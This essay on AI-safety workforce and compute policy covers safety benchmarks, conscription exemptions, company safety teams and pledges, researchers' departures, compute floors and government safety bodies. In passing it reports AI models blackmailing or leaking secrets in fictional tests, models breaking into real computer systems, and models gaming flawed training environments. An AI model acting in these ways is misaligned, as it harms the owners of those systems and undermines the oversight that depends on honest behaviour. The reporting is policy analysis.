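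One way to put the test into numbers is to subtract the safety gain that ordinary capability progress would have brought anyway:

*D* = Δ*S* − *β*Δ*C*

Δ*S* is the gain in safety, Δ*C* the gain in capability, and *β* the number of safety points that usually come with each point of capability. Suppose the monitoring software raises the detection of dangerous actions by 12 points and the agents' task success by 4, and *β* is 1.5. The capability gain accounts for 6 of the 12 points, so *D* is 6 and the work passes. If task success had risen by 8 points, *D* would be zero.

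Hendrycks and Mazeika used the test to question some popular safety topics. Training a model on users' preferences can make it more capable in general, because users prefer cleverer models. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, which developers want anyway. They suggested working on honesty and calibration instead. When a well-calibrated model assigns 70 per cent confidence to its answers, about 70 per cent of them are right.

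Some researchers argue that certain safety problems appear only in more capable systems, so safety teams have to help build them. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that many neglected problems do not require safety teams to do this, and that the rest of the field would supply the capable systems. This is good advice for a researcher choosing a topic, but it assumes she will get access to those systems, and an independent group may not.

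The test is awkward as a rule for designation because it measures a finished method, and an agency has to designate an engineer before she has built anything. It also leaves out work with no metric. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves warn against demanding a direct link between a piece of work and a particular failure, because accidents also have diffuse causes such as a poor safety culture or an under-resourced safety team. An engineer who got her colleagues to report faults promptly might prevent more harm than one with an excellent benchmark score, but her work would not count under the test.

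### The safetywashing study

Two years later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach from single methods to whole benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their earlier argument.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. That combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.

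Ren and colleagues then used the Spearman correlation to compare how models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Every safety benchmark was scored so that a higher number meant a safer model. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low.

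| Topic | Measure that tracked capability | Measure that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with users' preferences | Quality of conversation (MT-Bench), 0.79 | None reported |
| Machine ethics | Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS), 0.82 | Not flattering the user (Sycophancy), −0.67 |
| Truthfulness | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 0.81 | None reported |
| Scalable oversight, or supervising systems that outperform people | Questions on long texts (QuALITY), 0.89 | None reported |
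| Calibration | Brier score, 0.96 | Root-mean-square calibration error, 0.20 |
| Resisting hostile inputs | Deliberately difficult language questions (ANLI), 0.82 | Human-written jailbreaks, −0.31 |
| Dangerous knowledge | None reported | Biosecurity questions, −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Scores on some others fell as capability increased, because more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone make a biological weapon.

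The calibration results are the strongest evidence against designating work by topic. The two measures address the same subject and can use the same data, but the Brier score follows accuracy almost perfectly and the other measure hardly at all. The Brier score rewards a model for correct answers as well as for appropriate confidence, and across many models correctness has the larger effect. Putting "calibration" on a list of safety topics would therefore admit work on both measures, while removing "machine ethics" because of the ETHICS result would exclude the research on flattery.

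However, a high correlation doesn't prove that the researcher is doing capability work. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model. The correlation suggests that larger models will probably reduce the problem anyway, so a safety researcher might do more good elsewhere. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The study left out interpretability and anomaly detection, which lacked well-established benchmarks, so its results don't apply to the monitoring engineer.

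Ren and colleagues also described three ways work gets labeled as safety research. People assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety research, companies report flattering scores to improve their image, and applicants describe capability projects as safety projects to win grants. The first habit would undermine designation by person, the second designation by employer, and the third designation by project. A legal reservation would give people a stronger reason for all three.

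### What later work changed

The models in the 2024 study were mostly chat models such as Llama-3, but developers now worry at least as much about agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, is close to the monitoring engineer's job, because the model has to read records of what agents did and identify which were unsafe.

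R-Judge's headline score is easy to game. About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69 out of 1. That beat five of the 21 models with valid results, though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. If an agency judged a monitoring team by this score, the team could do respectably with a monitor that flagged every record as unsafe.

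The link with capability also depended on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge results with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The correlation was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model labeled safe. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. An agency that applied the 2024 method at that point would have classed the work as capability work, then had to reclassify it after 20 models.

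Other early patterns faded too. Among seven models, those that did better at recognising safe records did worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. In fictional tests, more capable models seemed more inclined to blackmail people or leak secrets. The correlation between capability and good behaviour weakened from −0.44 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40, but the uncertainty was too wide to establish a real change. Wang and colleagues call their analyses exploratory, and they ran each model only once per benchmark. Their results support the 2024 study's call for measurement, but also suggest that a single correlation is a poor basis for deciding anyone's job.

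*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) nonetheless proposes using the correlation to decide funding. (A Pigouvian measure taxes or subsidises an activity to account for its effects on others.) A fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stayed below a threshold, with a margin for error. One advantage is that applicants would know the standard in advance. But Ren and colleagues calculated correlations for benchmarks across many finished models, and a proposed project has no such figure. The fund would have to use the figure for a related benchmark, and applicants would soon learn to name one with a low correlation.

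Existing benchmarks also cover too little to decide on their own who qualifies. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 81 per cent tested only known risks that their designers had specified in advance. About 79 per cent relied mainly or solely on simple proportions, such as the share of attacks that succeeded, and only 36 distinguished harms by severity. If designation depended on these benchmarks, a researcher looking for a kind of failure nobody has seen before would struggle to qualify. Benchmark results are still useful evidence for a panel that can also read the proposal and question the engineer.

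### A ready-made list of skills

An agency could designate skills instead of judging projects. LawAI's 2025 paper on surge capacity sorts the specialists a government might need in an AI emergency into eight categories, and an appendix adds a ninth, security engineering.

| Category | Examples of the skills |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Alignment, interpretability, making a model forget dangerous knowledge |
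| Model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) | Designing tests, spotting deception, tracing the cause of an incident |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Detecting collusion and feedback loops between agents |
| Engineering and hardware implementation and monitoring | Watching deployed models, undoing changes, shutting systems down |
| Adversarial defence | Finding hidden triggers and poisoned training data |
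| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Blocking jailbreaks and malicious instructions |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing where data came from and who altered it |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking a system against standards, writing the case that it is safe |

The list is more useful than job titles because it describes what people can do. It also includes security staff without first requiring a definition of "safety". LawAI offers it as a starting point for agencies taking stock of their own staff and expects them to revise it as the technology changes.

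The monitoring engineer fits at least three categories. Foundational research includes monitoring a model's written reasoning, the engineering category includes monitoring deployed models, and application security includes monitoring for abuse. She qualifies easily, but an agency that added up the number of people in each category would count her three times.

A larger problem is that skills do not distinguish safety work from capability work. The first category includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Hendrycks and Mazeika used this kind of preference training as an example of a safety aim that predictably advances capabilities too, and developers use it to improve products. A reservation that covered everyone with this skill would include many people who mainly work on capabilities.

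LawAI also designed the list for national security emergencies. All seven of its example crises require people who evaluate and attack models, and none requires application-layer specialists, although those specialists may prevent a great deal of everyday misuse. The list could work almost unchanged for a reserve that the government calls up in a crisis. It could also identify candidates for a permanent reservation, but somebody would still have to check what they were working on.

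### How three countries exempt technical staff from military service

South Korea, Ukraine and Russia already decide which technical workers to spare from the armed forces. None of them has to separate safety work from capability work. Avoiding the armed forces is also a much greater reward than a company's safety label would bring, so people have more reason to cheat. The schemes are most useful as evidence about who certifies workers and where certification fails.

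South Korea conscripts men, but its technical research personnel scheme lets some scientists and engineers do research instead. Candidates generally need at least a master's degree in science or engineering and a position at a laboratory designated by the Military Manpower Administration. Doctoral students have a separate route. Participants serve three years, while army conscripts serve 18 months. For years the annual quota was 2,500, including 1,000 doctoral students. In November 2019 the government announced that it would cut the other 1,500 places to 1,200 by 2026 and require doctoral students to spend one of their three years in a company or research institute.

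The longer term discourages people who merely want to avoid the army, and the quota forces laboratories to compete for places. But the agency relies heavily on employers to report whether participants do the work. In 2007 the authorities made the rapper Psy serve a second time after prosecutors found that he had neglected his job at a software company under a sister scheme for industrial technicians. Employers also have unusual power over honest participants, who can be sent back to military duty if they lose their place. The scheme's effect on careers is hard to measure because participants, who may well go on to earn more than other conscripts, already had postgraduate degrees.

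Ukraine certifies the employer first. Under a Cabinet of Ministers resolution of January 2023, authorities can recognise a company as critical if it meets enough of a set of criteria, which include taxes paid, foreign currency earned and membership of Diia City, a special tax and legal regime for technology companies. A critical company then chooses which employees to reserve, normally up to half of those liable for mobilisation, for up to a year at a time. This partly answers the objection that central planners lack the knowledge to make such choices well.

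Investigators in Ukraine have alleged that some managers sold nominal jobs to men who wanted to avoid mobilisation. In late 2024 the government reviewed which companies deserved critical status and introduced a pay threshold of 20,000 hryvnias a month, which was two and a half times the minimum wage. Pay is easy to verify, but a pay threshold favours rich employers. A similar threshold for AI safety would suit frontier developers and could exclude university groups or small charities.

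Russia adopted its exemption within days of invading Ukraine, as technology workers were leaving the country. In a decree of 2 March 2022, the president promised that employees of accredited IT companies could defer conscription. Rules issued later that month required a relevant degree, a full-time job and usually 11 months' work at accredited companies in the previous year, with an exception for recent graduates. Companies sent names to the digital ministry, which passed them to the defence ministry. The government set no quota, and a man kept the deferment as long as he met the conditions. The defence ministry announced a separate exemption for IT specialists when Russia began its partial mobilisation that September.

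With no quota, accreditation was the main limit on the number of exemptions, and the government tightened its conditions in the autumn of 2022. In December, the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left and not returned. The figure suggests that many workers did not think the promise of a deferment was reason enough to stay, but nobody knows how many more would have left without the exemption.

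All three countries approve the employer and then apply a second test to the worker, so officials don't have to judge individual projects. At an AI developer, the employer test would do little to separate safety staff from capability staff, because the safety team would qualify the whole company. Selection would therefore depend almost entirely on the worker test. Ukraine's version, in which the company names individuals up to a limit, could be adapted for safety if the company also had to record what each of them was working on.

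## Reserving staff and compute inside a company

A developer could adopt a rule like Ukraine's without waiting for a ministry, and publish the totals. It could also protect a whole team, set aside a share of its money or compute, move staff to safety work for a few months, or pay people to stay in safety posts. Managers should be better than officials at choosing whom to reserve, but they can drop the scheme when a launch date slips.

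### What a company can promise

A protected team has its own leader and budget and reports to someone outside the product organisation. That person must agree before anyone borrows the team's members for a launch, so everyone knows whose job it is to object. But the company can still leave the team without the resources to do its work, or disband it and still employ all its members.

Unlike a fixed number, a percentage floor grows with the company. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers and engineers reserves 100 of them for safety, then hires 500 more for capability work. It still meets a commitment to employ 100 safety staff, but their share has fallen from 10 per cent to 6.7 per cent. A 10 per cent floor would require another 50.

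A floor on safety spending lets managers decide how to divide the money between people and chips. Because chips are so expensive, one large experiment might meet the year's target without anyone moving to safety work. A floor on compute avoids arguments about who is a safety researcher but leads to new ones about which computing jobs count as safety work, as with Anthropic's 6 per cent figure.

Temporary transfers are quick because the staff already work at the company and know its systems. They suit work with a clear end, such as closing known security holes, but work poorly for long research projects because the staff leave at about the time they start to be useful.

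Pay can help keep researchers in safety work only if the company ties it to that work. An ordinary share grant rewards a researcher for staying at the company, even if she moves to a product team. A bonus that stops when she leaves safety work would give her a reason to stay in it. Promotion matters too. If a company promotes people for shipping products, a researcher whose findings delay a launch damages her own career. Developers publish little about how they pay and promote safety staff, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has dealt with these problems.

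### Why people need compute, and compute needs people

A researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes models deceptive has to train several versions of a model and run thousands of tests on each. Without chips, she can design the experiment but can't run it.

Day-to-day safeguards also use a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed to monitor its models at roughly 20 per cent of the compute used to run the monitored models. If a company spent 40 of its 100 units of compute on running monitored agents, monitoring would take another 8. That alone would satisfy a 5 per cent safety floor, even if safety research got no compute. Anyone who writes a compute floor therefore has to decide whether monitoring counts toward it.

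When a safety team gets compute matters as well as how much it gets. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped much of the work on its research computers until it could move each job to a more secure environment. It moved safety and alignment jobs first, but in mid-August many jobs involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting. More safety staff would not have shortened the wait unless they could build secure environments. Priority can be worth more to a safety team than a percentage of the year's compute, because a company could meet the percentage by providing chips only on days when no other team wants them.

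Reserving compute without enough staff also fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated system for checking its reinforcement learning environments, the scored tasks on which a model practises during training. Some environments let a model score well by cheating, and Anthropic has found that such defects contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. A person had to review each environment the system flagged, and faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them. More compute might have helped the system find more faults, but it would also have lengthened the backlog.

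A company that is serious about a reservation would therefore specify people and compute together. It might reserve 100 researchers, 10 per cent of research compute, and guaranteed time on the newest models. If it later doubled the team without raising the compute share, each researcher's share would halve.

### OpenAI's pledge and its safety teams

OpenAI tried to reserve staff and compute for safety work in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised this work 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years.

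As worded, this was a smaller promise than a continuing 20 per cent share of OpenAI's compute, because it left out any chips the company bought later. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, it would have 16 times as much after four years, and 20 per cent of the original stock would be 1.25 per cent of the new total.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never come close to receiving its promised 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (NDTV, *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*). OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing how much compute the team got. It had made the promise voluntarily, and no outsider had the right to inspect its records.

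Other safety leaders soon left OpenAI. According to the newsletter Obsolete, John Schulman, who led alignment work, went to Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, the safety lead, left in November and later joined the start-up Thinking Machines. OpenAI also closed a team working on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Çıtak (2026) reports in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that the company disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 and moved the members to other divisions.

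In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI described the change as streamlining, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

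OpenAI then denied the report, telling the news site TNW that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Its statement agrees with much of the newspaper's report. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) explains that both describe senior staff taking separate responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run preparedness, moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves.

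A promise to keep the team would have caught this change, but a staff floor would not, because the number of safety staff may have stayed the same. It is harder to say whether the promise would have made anyone safer. Specialists who sit beside the engineers see problems earlier, and people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. But one team responsible for every catastrophic risk can notice dangers that span several subjects, and outsiders know whom to blame if it misses them.

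OpenAI slowed its next model in early August, after the reported closure, because the model's hacking abilities might have reached the company's critical threshold. The new arrangement therefore did not prevent restraint on that occasion. TNW points out that OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision, so it is unclear whether the specialists forced it or senior management would have slowed the model anyway.

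### Anthropic's temporary transfer

Anthropic moved a larger group in 2026. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, and Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, though the company did not publish how many. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

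Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer, so the transfer lasted two or three months for most people. Anthropic described the transfer on 31 August in a post about its response to incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Most of the work, though, came before the company disclosed those incidents in July.

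Some of the work clearly counts as safety work. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and tightened the isolated environments in which jobs run. These measures make it harder for someone to steal a model and for a model to escape. Work on privacy and reliability is different, because any large software company owes these to its customers. Anthropic gave no breakdown of the 150, so those who did safety work could be a majority or a minority.

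Even if all 150 transferred engineers stayed for three months, they did 37.5 person-years of work, less than a third of what the 119 full-time safety staff whom Glass.ai found at Anthropic do in a year. Product engineers also can't easily replace alignment researchers, and the company did not claim that they had.

Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in the transfer, especially those run by outside organisations. The July incidents happened in those evaluations, after someone left internet access open in a third party's test environment. Moving people quickly helps with weaknesses that managers already know about, but it can miss others.

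Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. The people who had built the environments tested and repaired them, while other teams rebuilt the underlying software. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults and restored them only after fixing them. For that month, people who normally help make models more capable were removing defects that teach models to cheat, and nobody had to change teams. Stopping the competing work may be the simplest way to reserve staff for a short time, though the company loses ground if rivals carry on.

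### Researchers who left

People whom a company assigns to a safety team can still resign. In September 2026 two members of Google DeepMind's safety team, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced that they had left. Engels had enjoyed the work and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India (2026). He joined METR to study how AI systems come to misbehave and whether existing safeguards work, because he thought AI could well cause serious harm within five years. Chughtai wanted companies to slow down, coordinate and disclose more, and he planned to help more people work on preventing catastrophes.

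David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned around the start of October after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, his complaint was more about culture than missing rules, because the company went from launch to launch with too little room for care. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that he and his colleagues were so busy with current projects that they had little time to argue for changes from inside. He decided that outside pressure would do more. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its practices and could stop training or delay a release when necessary.

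Robinson's account suggests that a company can fill every safety post and still use up its safety staff's time on paperwork for the next release. A count of posts would not show this, so a reservation would also have to keep some of the staff's hours free of launch work.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. It accused them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. A reservation could hardly forbid dismissal for such a breach, if there was one, but it could require the company to fill the posts again.

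Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September was the most famous departure of the season, but it did not take a researcher away from safety work. He had spent three years on research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first". Two of the company's senior safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of what he said but stayed in their jobs, which suggests that people who share a concern about the danger can differ on where they can do most to reduce it.

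Some of those who leave have given up on persuading their employers. New York Magazine interviewed eight former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarises their complaints, including that leaders listened carefully, promised change and then did nothing. Others objected to military contracts or thought they could study job losses better from outside.

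These cases show that assigning people to safety work isn't enough to keep them there, but they don't show how many safety researchers are leaving. Reporters cover people who resign in public, and nobody has published turnover rates for safety teams. A departure isn't always a loss to the field. Engels left Google DeepMind but still does safety work, and he may now be able to examine several companies' models instead of one.

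### Contracts that make leaving costly

An employer can also write contracts that discourage people from leaving. A company that wanted to reserve safety staff could use three common kinds.

| Tool | How it works | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compete clause | Bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time | Void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business | Enforceable if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary |
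| Notice period on full pay ("garden leave") | Keeps a departing employee on the payroll but away from the office and from rivals | Unreliable, since most employees may leave at once and a long enforced wait may amount to a void restraint | Generally lawful if the contract provides for it, though a court may refuse to enforce a very long one |
| Share vesting | Releases shares in stages, so that anyone who leaves early loses the rest | Lawful | Lawful |

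California's ban on noncompete clauses matters most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Since 2024 the state has also applied the ban to clauses signed elsewhere. For contracts made from January 2026, another California law voids most terms that require workers to repay an employer if they leave. It exempts some signing bonuses tied to no more than two years' service.

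In Britain, judges decide case by case whether a non-compete is reasonable. The Conservative government announced a three-month limit in 2023 but never legislated for it. In November 2025 the Labour government asked for views on several reforms, from a limit on length to a complete ban. An employer would probably have to argue that the clause protected its secrets, because wanting to keep more people in safety work is not obviously a business interest.

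Non-competes are also badly suited to reserving researchers for safety work. They stop a researcher from joining a rival's safety team as well as its product team, and they don't prevent her own manager from moving her to capability work. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some British staff to non-competes for up to a year on full pay. If a safety researcher spends that year at home, she does no safety research for either her employer or a competitor.

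Vesting is lawful in both places, but it deters moves to some employers more than others. Suppose a researcher will receive shares worth $1 million in two months. A rich rival can offer her $1 million to replace them, but a charity or a government agency can't. Vesting may therefore do most to stop people from leaving for independent safety work. It can also fail with people who leave on principle. Coxon resigned two months before his shares were due to vest, according to NDTV. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists Coxon's pledge to give his equity away, so he apparently had some other shares, perhaps from OpenAI.

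Huxiu also notes that companies have sometimes let departing staff keep shares they had already earned only if they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, refused to sign exit terms that would have stopped him speaking about his concerns. OpenAI withdrew these terms in 2024 after a public outcry. Such promises would be especially harmful at a company that reserves staff or compute for safety, because former staff are among the few people who can reveal whether a safety team received the compute it was due.

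### How large a floor

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *How to pace the US frontier*, written by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes a much tighter rule, under which companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research.

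The two proposals are shares of different totals. The first is a third of the research budget, which includes salaries but not the cost of serving customers, while the second is 25 per cent of all the compute the company uses. One way to compare them is to treat the first as a third of research compute and apply it to Gan's assumed starting split.

| Allocation | Customers | Safety | Capability | Safety as a share of research compute |
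|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting split | 45% | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| One third of research compute | 45% | 18.3% | 36.7% | 33% |
| AI Futures Project's floors | 70% | 25% | 5% | 83% |

The AI Futures Project's rule would take away nine-tenths of the compute that capability researchers have in Gan's split. If the pace of their work rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, it would fall to about 32 per cent of its earlier level. The AI Futures Project also supposes that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent of compute, which would raise the pace to about 45 per cent.

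Neither floor would require a company to reassign anyone. But capability researchers with a tenth of their former compute would have much less to do, and many would presumably switch to safety or product work or leave. A compute floor could therefore shift staff without anyone choosing who moves. The AI Futures Project would also let companies donate the compute to outside safety charities, so a developer could meet the floor with a very small safety team of its own.

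The group would start the floor at about 5 per cent rather than 25 per cent, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capability, and raise it once the research proved useful. It also recommends a pilot at between 5 and 20 per cent. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code, so any capability advance would help their rivals too. Auditors would then not have to separate safety from capability job by job. However, the research could become less relevant, because companies would be reluctant to run experiments they had to publish on their most secret systems.

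A company could get around the customer floor by selling its AI services to an outside firm, having that firm use them to generate training data, and buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying such data and from training on their customers' use of their models.

It would apply the strictest version once AI can do all the work of human software engineers, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. The compute floor would still have an effect then, even if reserving engineers no longer did.

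### Who should give up the compute

Extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to find which source hurts customers less for the same reduction in risk.

The model covers one developer over 18 months, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A regulator divides the developer's compute among capability research, safety research and customers to minimise the chance of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator may not reduce customers' services over the period by more than 11.5 per cent or delay any stage of capability by more than 12 months.

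Danger depends on how capable the AI is and on how much its capability is increasing. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. The speed of learning, compared with the starting split, is

*y* = ½ + ½√(*s*/5)

where *s* is safety's percentage share of compute. Half the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a developer learns something from watching the models it already runs. The rest has diminishing returns. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 per cent raises the speed of learning by about 21 per cent.

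The cumulative hazard *H* is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). With the starting split, this probability is 75 per cent, so *H* is about 1.39. Taking compute for safety from customers, and using more of it early, lowers the probability to 51 per cent and roughly halves *H*, to about 0.71. Using compute early helps because the knowledge gained from safety work then protects against more of the danger.

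Taking the compute from capability research instead slows the arrival of more capable models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But people are also exposed to each generation of models for longer, and customers wait longer for better ones. If a developer halved the share for capability research, it would finish after about 22 months instead of 18.

The model assumes that capability research stops at the end, which frees its chips. The better source of safety compute depends on whether customers can then use those chips. If they can, they lose a lot with every month of delay, so it is better to take the safety compute from them during the 18 months. If they can't, they lose little from delay, and capability research should contribute too. In the baseline, taking the compute from customers is better if their share of compute after the end is above 63.5 per cent. Their share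 would be 95 per cent if they could use all the freed compute and 45 per cent if they could use none of it.

Gan measures customer services on an index and compares sources of compute by how much hazard is removed per unit of service lost. Taking compute from customers removes 0.084. Taking it from capability research removes 0.062 if customers could use all the freed chips, and 0.111 if they could use none.

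The answer also depends on the starting split. If capability research began with more than about 64 per cent of compute, taking compute from it would do less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use everything it freed. Gan thinks this applies to the developer that spent at least 73 per cent of its compute budget on things other than paying customers, though some of that spending may not have been on capability research. A higher limit on lost services also favours taking compute from research, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have less compute left.

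The fall from 75 to 51 per cent depends on assumptions Gan built into the model, so it is not an estimate of what a safety floor would achieve. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose members chose it as a judgement. The same example supposes that requiring developers to show their work was safe could reduce the risk to 40 per cent. Gan treated that requirement as a 12-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would reduce the risk to 40 per cent. Gan therefore assumes from the outset that safety research works well. With a starting risk of 25 per cent and a similar assumption about the pause, the same policy lowers the risk to 14 per cent. Gan calls the results a conditional scenario, and they are more useful for comparing ways to pay for safety than for predicting the remaining risk.

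The model also leaves out staff. Safety knowledge grows when safety's share of compute rises, as if there were always enough researchers with good experiments to run. In the model, customers can pay for a steady rise in that share from 5 to almost 15 per cent. A real developer that nearly tripled the share without enlarging its safety team should expect to learn less than the formula predicts.

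## Attracting people into public safety work without compulsion

A government can also hire its own safety staff, who will still be there if a developer changes its priorities. It would probably start by advertising permanent posts. If those attracted too few people, it could borrow specialists from other organisations, put contractors on retainer, set up a reserve for emergencies, or pay for students' training in exchange for later service. People can turn down any of these offers, so the results depend on the pay, the conditions and the work.

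The fullest account of the American options is the 2025 surge-capacity study, which LawAI wrote with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA. Its plans are for stints of days or weeks, but safety research takes years, so some routes that suit an emergency would do little for that work.

### Permanent posts

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. In 2025 it advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, depending on seniority. More than half of the highest package was an allowance for technical skill, which the institute adds to an ordinary civil service salary. Frontier developers pay far more, but the allowance presumably helps the institute compete with universities and smaller companies.

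The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy officers as well as engineers. The office hired many of its technical specialists as contract agents, a fixed-term grade for EU citizens. Basic pay in that grade started at a little over €4,000 a month, before allowances.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The Institute for Progress puts the 2026 figure at $15 million because it counts half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.

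Fist and colleagues want the center to have 184 staff and $84 million. The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies that by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, which gives about $351,000 per employee, or $64.7 million for 184 people. Overheads add 10 per cent, bringing the total to $71.1 million. Contractors and grants add 10 per cent of that sum and compute adds 8 per cent, for a total of $83.9 million.

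On these assumptions, each employee costs about $456,000 a year. The center's $10 million would pay for about 22 people, and the $27 million the president requested for 2027 would pay for about 59. The estimate uses one salary for everyone, so it overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. It also leaves less than $6 million for compute, which would suit a body that tests other people's models and does little large-scale research of its own.

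The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to the task as Britain does. This comparison proves little, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

Support for a bigger budget extends beyond think tanks. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsoring a bill to give the center a basis in law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, but its allocation was still $10 million ten months after the hearing.

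The center has had other problems that more money would not fix. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the center's parent institute took over temporarily. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, while others feared that politics would influence its findings.

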